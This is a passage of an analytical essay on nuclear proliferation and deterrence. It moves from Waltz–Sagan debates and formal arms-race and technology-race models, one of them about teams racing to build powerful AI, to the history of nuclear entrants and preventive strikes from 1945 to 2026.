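Kenneth Waltz argued in his 1981 essay *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, and later in his debate with Scott Sagan, that getting nuclear weapons changes how a government behaves. In a conventional war, the stronger side can hope to win with bearable losses. Against a nuclear opponent, even the stronger side may lose several cities, and hardly anything it could gain would be worth that. Retaliation need not be certain to deter, because an attacker who expected to destroy all but two or three warheads would still hold back. The attacker could also seldom be sure of having found them all, since warheads are small and easy to hide. A small force is therefore enough to deter an attack, and its owner has little reason to race for a large one.

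Waltz expected new holders to feel these pressures whatever their ideology, because the pressures come from the weapon and the danger of being destroyed. He preferred gradual spread to either no spread or rapid spread, which would give new holders and their neighbours less time to adjust. In the formula, his argument requires each holder's risk to fall at least as fast as the number of holders rises. Some statistical work suggests that new nuclear states do become more restrained with experience, but this would mean that their first years are more dangerous than later ones.

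Sagan agrees that governments have strong reasons to be careful, but doubts that the organisations in charge of the weapons will act with the same care. Armed forces follow fixed routines, defend their budgets and favourite weapons, and train officers to expect war and to value the offensive. Officers may therefore press for preventive war, which is most worrying where soldiers run the government. They may also fail to protect the weapons, as in the early 1950s, when the American bomber force sat on a few exposed bases until civilian analysts pressed for a change. Sagan adds that complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another will produce accidents that nobody foresaw. Waltz answers that a small arsenal is simpler to look after than the superpowers' enormous ones.

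Much of the disagreement is about how a small new arsenal would be deployed. Six bombs in one bunker are easy to guard but also easy to destroy. Six bombs on six trucks, with crews who can fire if they lose contact with the capital, would probably survive an attack, but a thief would have six targets and any of the six crews could make a mistake. It is therefore hard for Waltz to claim that the same small force is both in safe custody and likely to survive an attack. A new holder that fears attack will probably disperse its bombs despite the added risks.

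The established powers faced this choice too. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. The United States later had electronic locks that keep a warhead from detonating without a code. The locks improve custody, but a commander who never receives the code cannot retaliate.

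Even if Waltz is right about nuclear war, holders that feel safe from it may fight more conventional wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) traces this idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1965. American strategists worried that the Soviet Union might invade Western Europe because it felt safe from nuclear war. Many of them wanted to make such an invasion more likely to escalate to nuclear war, which meant deliberately making the nuclear balance less stable.

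### Two missile stocks

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito formally modelled how many weapons make a force secure. Their early work, such as *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974), derives the value of a stock of missiles from a model of how a nuclear war would unfold, in which weapons have uncertain effectiveness and take effect after a delay. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* describes a later version in which each side has two thresholds of expected destruction. A side will not start a war above the higher threshold and still regards war as an option below the lower one, while deterrence is unreliable between the two.

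In a hypothetical case, each missile fired at the other side's missiles destroys half a missile on average. A government will not attack if it expects 20 or more missiles to survive and hit back, and it considers an attack acceptable if it expects 5 or fewer.

| A's missiles | B's missiles | B's survivors if A strikes | A's survivors if B strikes | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | No strike possible | A has a monopoly |
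| 60 | 20 | 0 | 50 | A can afford to strike |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 | B's deterrent is unreliable |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | Each deters the other |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | Both deterrents are unreliable |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Either can afford to strike |
| 0 | 0 | No strike possible | No strike possible | No missiles |

On a graph with side A's missiles along the bottom and side B's up the side, mutual deterrence occupies a wedge that opens towards the top right, where both stocks are large. Deterrence is unreliable in a belt around the wedge. Beyond that belt, near the bottom left corner and along both axes, at least one side can strike without suffering unacceptable retaliation. An entrant that builds from 0 to 60 missiles against a rival with 60 has to pass through these dangerous regions before it reaches the wedge. Two rivals who begin in the wedge and disarm together have to pass through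 them in the other direction. This is why Intriligator and Brito could claim that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war.

With ten missiles each, either government could strike at little loss to itself. That alone gives neither a reason to strike, but each knows the other could and may not want to wait. The result also depends heavily on how many enemy missiles each missile destroys on average. If that number were one, a first strike would leave an equal rival with nothing at any size of stock, the wedge would disappear, and building more missiles would never bring safety. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, questions the model's conditions for starting and deterring a nuclear attack, as well as its picture of nuclear war, and offers alternatives.

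The model counts missiles and has only two holders, so it supports a peak at intermediate arsenal sizes. Extending it to the number of holders takes further assumptions. If the example had a third state, also with 60 missiles, any two states attacking together would destroy all of the other's missiles. Equal build-ups would not prevent this, because two attackers with *M* missiles each always destroy *M*. But a state that attacked alone and fired everything at one rival would have no missiles left to face the other. A third holder can therefore make a first strike easier or much more foolish, depending on the alliances.

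### Races to get there first

Entrants usually compete to acquire a technology before anyone has mastered it, and rushing is itself dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model fits other races with a large prize for coming first. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (no worse than the team's own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

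When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When it is small, cutting corners can win. If no team knows even its own capability, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) whenever *en* exceeds *μ*. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
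|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In such a race, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of a smaller group. This protection disappears when teams also know each other's abilities, because the leader then cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, and with more teams the runner-up usually is close.

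The teams in this model are competing to become the first holder. The race ends with the first success or disaster, so the model covers only the step from no holders to one. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the last assumption for two states. A better score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory, and they call the strength of this effect decisiveness. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and 95% if it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. When both sides' capabilities are published, states compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close. In the case Emery-Xu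 and colleagues plot, open information is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, after which it is safer for each state to know only its own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples show how their model might work but do not test it. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to one pound in 1939 and 1940, and scientists on several sides were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans spent heavily and stopped publishing, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to rising decisiveness. But the United States also entered the war in those years, so enmity rose too. The late 1950s "missile gap" is a better example of bad information. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet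 Union had 4.

One extension bears directly on a growing number of holders because the loser of the race also tests the technology and can cause the disaster. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both are less careful. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two contribute equally to overall safety, each puts only 55% as much effort into safety as it would if only the winner could cause the disaster. The exception is when the incentives are so weak that both choose full safety anyway.

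Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time and choose in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait until they can do so more safely. In one example, a state that deploys the best version it has just learned to build runs an 11% risk of disaster, while a state one step ahead can deploy something equally capable at a 1% risk. A laggard that hates the prospect of losing, and whose crude version has a fair chance of winning, will accept the 11% risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate or the crude version is nearly useless, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up.

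The spread of a capability to a rival can raise or lower the risk, even when the number of competitors stays at two. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with one leader and two laggards, or two leaders and one laggard. A three-way tie is safest when enmity and the performance of the crude version are both high, and a single leader is safest when either is fairly low. They suspect that extra competitors would still add risk in a world without secrets, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting. These results describe the least dangerous way the states could play the game, so actual rivals might face more danger.

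Giving rivals safety knowledge does not always reduce the total risk of disaster. In one case with low enmity, when the most powerful version of the technology has slightly more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it. Making it somewhat safer tempts them to use it, and the total risk rises. Only large safety improvements reliably reduce it.

### When more investment favours defence

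The number of holders and the amount they invest often grow together, and investment can itself cause attackers' advantage to peak. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. Stafford and colleagues describe the result for cyber technology as an inverted U, in which further investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

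Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 10% that is 0.9, because the attacker finds few flaws. It rises to 2.5 at 50% and falls back to 0.9 at 90%, because the defender has repaired nearly all of them.

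If ten attackers search independently and a flaw counts as dangerous when any of them can use it, the expected number of dangerous flaws is 5.9 at *q* = 10%, 5.0 at 50% and 1.0 at 90%. The peak is much higher, at roughly seven dangerous flaws, and comes earlier, at *q* of about 21%. Extra attackers do the most harm when defenders are poor at finding flaws, and very little once defenders find almost all of them. The number of dangerous flaws rises and then falls because the stock of flaws is limited and defenders can repair them permanently, whereas a city has no equivalent repair against a nuclear warhead.

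## Nuclear weapons from one holder to five, 1945 to 1991

The number of states with nuclear weapons rose from one in 1945 to five in 1964. From then until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the main nuclear rivalry was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Four more states acquired nuclear weapons before 1991, under different conditions and mostly in secret.

### The American monopoly

According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both supported attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear bomb. They reasoned that if someone should have fought Hitler early, the United States should deal with Stalin while it alone had the bomb.

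Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds the same thinking inside the American armed forces. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons in a classified memo. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, headed by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that President Truman should consider this advice and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him to study.

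Truman never adopted the proposal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes this mainly to Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, but Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to years when American planners thought mainly about how to win.

Moral aversion was easier to act on because the monopoly was militarily weak. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) puts the American stock at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these could not reach Soviet targets without bases abroad. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so the 1948 stock would have taken more than three weeks to ready. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the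 American bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target.

American planners expected the Soviet army, with about 175 divisions, to overrun Western Europe within six months. A military study in 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight. The planners therefore expected a war like the Second World War, with a retreat, a long bombing campaign and a return to the continent. In the two-period model's terms, war was destructive in the first period as well as the second. The American nuclear stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, so an attack was becoming more feasible just as the monopoly ended.

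The monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union from challenging the United States either. In June 1948 Stalin cut the road, rail and river routes to the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The first Soviet nuclear test was still fourteen months away, but he did not wait for it because the United States, Britain and France were about to create a West German state and he wanted to stop them.

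Avey stresses Stalin's caution. Stalin had tried partial restrictions in the spring to see how the Americans would react. During the blockade he left the air corridors open, did not jam the radar that guided the Western airlift, made few preparations for a wider war and allowed food and coal into West Berlin from the surrounding zone. He gave up the blockade after nearly a year. Avey attributes much of this restraint to fear that a war would turn nuclear. He acknowledges, however, that few Soviet records are available and that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

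Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, thinks the American bomb made Stalin cautious about war. It also made him stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. If Holloway is right, the American monopoly made a major war less likely and quarrels like the one over Berlin more likely.

### The Soviet Union catches up

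In Bas and Coe's model, the danger of preventive war ends when the rival gets the weapon. The best-known public calls for preventive war against the Soviet Union, however, came a year after the Soviet test of August 1949. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that the United States should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war" for peace. Gentile recounts that shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

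The timing of American interest in preventive war makes sense if what mattered was the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. NSC 68, a US government paper, estimated in April 1950 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years before it could launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States, so Americans who favoured war could still think there was time. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe, according to a review forum at H-Diplo/ISSF. President Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war in 1954, partly on moral and political grounds.

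The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test. In September 1949 the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean ruler, not to attack the South, but four months later Stalin agreed to help him. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China did more to change Stalin's mind than the bomb did, since the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its third bomb only at the end of December 1949. The bomb probably mattered more in Beijing, where leaders who wanted to enter the war argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the United States from using atomic weapons against them. The tiny Soviet arsenal may have helped widen a conventional war, even though the Soviet Union stayed out of open combat.

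Both superpowers then built weapons as fast as they could. Between 1950 and 1962 the American stock grew from 369 weapons to over 27,000, and the Soviet stock from a handful to about 3,300. In the 1950s both sides had a strong incentive to strike first if they thought the other was about to attack. An American first strike might have destroyed much of the Soviet force on the ground, which gave the United States a reason to strike and the Soviet Union a reason not to wait. Holloway gives two reasons why neither struck. Neither side believed it could escape retaliation entirely, and after the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s, each side's leaders knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and knew that the other side's leaders knew it too.

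Nikita Khrushchev, who came to lead the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, tried to exploit this shared fear. In November 1958 he announced that within six months he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending Western rights in Berlin. Eisenhower refused to say that a war over the city could stay conventional, and Khrushchev dropped the deadline. He gave Kennedy another deadline in June 1961 and let it pass as well, after building the Berlin Wall in August.

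Fear of a new holder may have been one cause of the Berlin crises. Gavin (2020) argues in *How Dangerous?* that Khrushchev put pressure on Berlin largely to deter the Americans from policies that were leading towards nuclear weapons for the West German army. On that view, the prospect of West German nuclear weapons contributed to one of the worst confrontations of the Cold War, although West Germany never acquired them. A comparison that includes only states that acquired nuclear weapons would attribute the crises to the Soviet entry, or to no transition at all.

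### Whether Cuba belongs to the transition

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send a force of 50,000 to Cuba, with nuclear-armed missiles that could reach American cities. The Americans discovered the missile sites in October. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, demanded that the missiles leave, and assembled an invasion force in Florida. Khrushchev told his colleagues that Soviet troops would respond if the Americans attacked, and that this could lead to a "big war". On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

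The Soviet Union was still catching up with the United States during the Cuban missile crisis, thirteen years after its first nuclear test. A rule that ends every transition after five or ten years would therefore leave the crisis out. In 1962 the Soviet Union had 36 intercontinental missiles and 72 submarine missiles, while the United States had 203 and 144. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba would narrow the gap quickly. Holloway infers from the make-up of the force sent there that narrowing the gap mattered more to Khrushchev than protecting the island. If the Soviet Union had already had several hundred intercontinental missiles at home, he would have had far less reason to risk putting missiles in Cuba.

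The unfinished transition therefore explains the start of the crisis fairly well, but it explains less about the danger once the crisis was under way. Both sides had raised the readiness of their forces, and an accident, an unauthorised shot or a misreading of the other's intentions could have led to war, just as it could have between equal powers. The American lead did not make Kennedy feel safe either. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. If that is true of Kennedy, the smaller Soviet force was already deterring him in 1962, several years before Soviet leaders could be confident that enough of it would survive an attack.

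### Britain and France

Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and France in February 1960, and neither new arsenal caused a crisis. Fuhrmann remarks that an American attack on British facilities would have been unthinkable between allies. The Soviet Union had more reason to object, but Britain and France belonged to NATO, the American-led alliance, so a raid on a French reactor would have risked war with the United States. Both countries already had American nuclear protection, and a few British or French bombs added little to the destruction Moscow had to expect.

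The British and French nuclear programmes strained relations with Washington. Britain wanted its own bomb partly because it worried that the Americans, who were less exposed to attack, might rashly start a war. The United States tried to hinder the French programme, which in Gavin's account produced only mistrust and enmity. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle demanded an equal say in Western nuclear strategy. He did not get it, and he took France out of NATO's military command in 1966.

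### China before and after its first test

American officials were much more worried about China, whose troops had fought theirs in Korea. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites or sending covert raiding parties, and his aides discussed such action with officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington. The Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who mentioned an "accidental drop" in his account of a White House meeting in June 1963. The government's official documentary history omits the passage.

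In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Historians disagree about whether he had bombing in mind. American officials were still considering action after his death. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, and that the Joint Chiefs studied options that included American nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was not interested in joining.

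Before China's first nuclear test, the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, suggests that a State Department study from April 1964 may have been influential. Its author judged that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks, and warned that a strike might miss important facilities and leave China able to continue its weapons program.

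An American attack on China's nuclear program could have missed an important target. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes a huge intelligence effort, but American analysts still expected China's first device to use plutonium, and thought a reactor at Baotou was the source. The device China exploded on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had not believed could produce enough by then. If American bombers had destroyed only the reactor, China could still have tested on the same day.

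Forecasts of what China would do with the bomb varied widely. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the air force, expected it to remain cautious. The State Department's intelligence bureau expected the same, citing China's weakness and the risk of nuclear retaliation. One Pentagon office assumed that the Chinese arsenal would grow rapidly, and wrote that by 1980 any serious conflict might kill 100 million Americans. China built few weapons, and the cautious forecasts proved much more accurate.

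Even so, China soon fought a far stronger nuclear power. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and clashes continued into the summer. Most historians think the Chinese leadership planned the ambush as a warning to Moscow. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. China and the Soviet Union opened talks that autumn, and the fighting stopped.

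China had had nuclear weapons for almost five years, but it could have done little damage to Soviet cities in retaliation. As in 1950, a stronger rival was considering an attack well after the entrant's first nuclear test. Both cases suggest that the danger of preventive war lasts until the entrant can reliably retaliate.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed entry

After the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, most officials in Washington regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but doubted they could prevent it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk even suggested giving them to friendly countries such as India and Japan. Gavin argues that the Chinese test helped change this attitude. President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to consider everything from attacking new holders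 to arming allies. It recommended using every means short of preventive attack to stop further spread. Rusk had already said in late 1963 that China accounted for 95% of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement in order to keep the bomb from West Germany.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. These states promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, and in return can expect help with civilian nuclear power.

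The treaty works mainly by reducing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb. A government that fears its neighbour will build one has a reason to build first. If both have renounced the weapon and admit inspectors, each can wait. This assurance was weak in the early years, and Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, compares the young treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out at first, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, and inspectors saw only the sites that governments declared to them. Controls tightened considerably after India's 1974 test, when supplier countries agreed on lists of nuclear exports that would require inspection.

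A Pentagon forecast from early 1963 gives a rough idea of how much the spread of nuclear weapons slowed. It listed eight countries that might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel did. India tested a year after the deadline, South Africa built its bombs later still, and the other four never acquired any. The treaty only partly explains this. West Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection, which Robichaud describes as part of a bargain in which allies gave up nuclear ambitions. The forecasters also tended to assume, wrongly in most cases, that a country able to build the bomb would do so.

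### Alarms between established holders

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and still destroy the other. That removed most of the incentive for a deliberate first strike, but serious danger remained.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers supplied opposite sides. When Israeli troops encircled an Egyptian army after a ceasefire, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed a joint Soviet-American force and hinted that he might send troops alone. On the night of 24 October American officials put US forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. Brezhnev sent no troops, and the alert soon ended. Israel, the most recent state to acquire nuclear weapons, had done so about six years earlier, but its arsenal did not cause the superpowers' confrontation.

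On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes, though some fighter aircraft had already taken off. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system gave warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Historians disagree about whether a NATO exercise that November, Able Archer, came close to provoking a Soviet strike.

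Both false alarms came from equipment the superpowers had bought to make retaliation certain. A force that might have to launch before enemy warheads arrive needs a warning system, and a commander may have only minutes to decide whether to trust it. Submarine missiles can be launched after an attack, so a mistaken warning matters less to a country that relies on them. The danger depends on how countries deploy their weapons, and it can last as long as that deployment does. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers still had a combined total of about 57,000 nuclear weapons.

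Even 1983 was partly a time of transition if shifts in relative strength count. The United States was about to install missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, which made Soviet leaders more anxious about how little warning they would have of an attack.

### Gavin's case against alarm

Gavin thinks that experts and officials have greatly exaggerated the danger posed by new nuclear states. In the late 1940s many considered a nuclear third world war almost inevitable. Later they expected dozens of nuclear states, and then nuclear terrorism. None of this happened. China is his best example. Mao's government had fought the United States, attacked India, presided over millions of deaths at home and talked of prevailing in a nuclear war. Yet the United States did not attack. Japan and Australia did not follow China in acquiring nuclear weapons, and within about a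 decade China was almost an American ally.

He also suggests self-interest as an explanation for Washington's alarm. A small nuclear arsenal can deter even a superpower, so each new holder limits what the United States can do. American leaders therefore had good reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even where they did not expect it to cause a nuclear war, which makes their warnings about catastrophe weaker evidence of actual danger.

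Gavin makes a strong argument against bombing a country that is acquiring nuclear weapons. His argument gives much less support to the view that the Cold War was safe, which he does not hold. He writes that declassified documents show many crises were more unstable than people had thought, and that the Berlin and Cuban crises would have been unlikely in a world without nuclear weapons. He also concedes that the policies he criticises may have helped to prevent disasters. His China example leaves out 1969, when the Soviet Union contemplated attacking China.

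### What a single case can establish

One case is enough to refute a general rule. American restraint before 1949 shows that a sole holder does not always attack a rival that is building the bomb, and the alarm of 1979 shows that a serious nuclear danger can arise without a new state acquiring the bomb. A well-documented case can also reveal motives. Records of what Khrushchev told his colleagues in October 1962 are better evidence of what he feared than the number of his missiles.

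A few cases are not enough to estimate a rate, because the result depends on the date chosen for the end of the transition. Seven dangerous episodes that involved both superpowers illustrate the problem: Korea, the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, Cuba, and the alarms of 1973, 1979 and 1983.

| End of the Soviet transition | Episodes per year during it | Episodes per year afterwards, to 1991 |
|---|---|---|
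| Five years after the first test (1954) | 1 in 5 years, or 0.20 | 6 in 37 years, or 0.16 |
| After the Cuban crisis (end of 1962) | 4 in 13 years, or 0.31 | 3 in 29 years, or 0.10 |

The transition looks three times as dangerous per year as the period after it if the later date is used, but nearly equal if the earlier date is used. With the earlier date, the transition looks safer than the later period if Stalin's bomb had little to do with the Korean War. The later date is easier to defend in theory, since Soviet forces were still vulnerable in the 1950s, but placing the boundary just after the worst crisis guarantees a large difference between the periods. The list is a selection of famous events, and the early 1950s had no missile-warning satellites to raise false alarms.

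Counting also treats a false alarm that lasted minutes as equal to the thirteen-day confrontation over Cuba. Kennedy afterwards put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. A one-in-three chance is as much risk as about forty years at 1% a year, so if Kennedy's lower figure is right, most of the period's danger probably fell in October 1962. If the true chance was 1%, the crisis added only as much risk as one year at that rate. Further research may show how close particular commanders came to firing, but it cannot establish the probability of war from one peaceful outcome. Gavin (2019) admits in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that historians' attachment to context and uncertainty disappoints officials who want lessons they can use.

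## Later nuclear programmes and the attacks on them, 1981 to 2026

Between 1981 and 2026, foreign governments bombed or invaded Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. India nearly bombed Pakistan's programme in the 1980s, and the United States nearly bombed North Korea's in 1994. Pakistan and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

| Date | Target | Who attacked, or considered it | Stage of the programme | Outcome |
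|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 and 1981 | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Iran, then Israel | Years from a weapon | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | India (considered) | Close to a weapon | No attack |
| 1991 | Iraq's nuclear sites | United States | Perhaps one to three years from a weapon | Inspectors dismantled the programme after the war |
| 1994 | North Korea's Yongbyon complex | United States (considered) | Possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs | A deal froze plutonium production until 2002 |
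| 2003 | Iraq | United States and Britain | No programme | Invasion and occupation |
| 2007 | Syria's al Kibar reactor | Israel | Reactor not yet running | Israel destroyed it and Syria did not rebuild |
| 2025 and 2026 | Iran's nuclear sites | Israel and the United States | Threshold state | Most enrichment plants wrecked, uranium stock unaccounted for |

None of the attacks in the table was on a state that already had a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann records one attempt that is not in the table. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, more than twenty years after Israel acquired nuclear weapons. The missiles came nowhere near the site, and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition.

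Fuhrmann argues that the stage of a programme matters, but that governments are also more likely to attack a state they have fought before, especially if it is a dictatorship. They also consider whether they could destroy the key sites by bombing and withstand the retaliation. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

### Attacks on Iraq and Syria

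Osiraq was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for civilian use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, inspected it. Iranian aircraft damaged the reactor slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would otherwise have built several bombs.

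The raid came earlier than Bas and Coe's model would suggest, since no Iraqi weapon was imminent. But Israel had reason to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Programmes also tend to add sites as they grow, so an attacker that waits may face a harder job. The worked example of Bas and Coe's model instead assumes that an attack is equally hard whenever it comes.

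People still argue about what the raid achieved. It closed off one route to plutonium, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that Osiraq was a poor source of plutonium as long as French technicians and IAEA inspectors were on the site, and that the raid led Iraq to continue the work in secret. The nuclear programme employed a few hundred Iraqis before the raid and several thousand by the end of the decade, many of them trying to enrich uranium at secret plants. Saddam already wanted a bomb, and the war with Iran gave him another reason, so the secret programme might have grown anyway. The raid probably delayed the plutonium route and made enrichment more urgent, but nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

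The 1991 Gulf War did much more damage to the programme, but Fuhrmann notes that American bombers missed some plants, partly because Washington did not know they existed. IAEA inspectors found and dismantled those plants only because a defeated Iraq had to let them in.

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming among other things that it had revived its nuclear programme. The head of the IAEA had told the Security Council two weeks earlier that his inspectors had found no evidence of this. An American-led search team later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. Saddam had left some doubt about his weapons, apparently to deter Iran.

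The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The invasion was the deadliest attack up to that time with preventing proliferation as a stated aim, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme when it was invaded. Debs and Monteiro use it as their example of mistakenly attacking a state that has no such programme.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and did not retaliate. Few governments condemned the raid.

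Osiraq and al Kibar were each the one indispensable facility in their country's nuclear programme. Neither reactor was running when it was attacked, and neither owner could retaliate forcefully. Nobody foresaw in 2007 that the jihadist group Islamic State would control much of the province around al Kibar from 2014 to 2017, when keeping a working reactor there in safe hands would have been a serious problem.

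### Two programmes that nobody bombed

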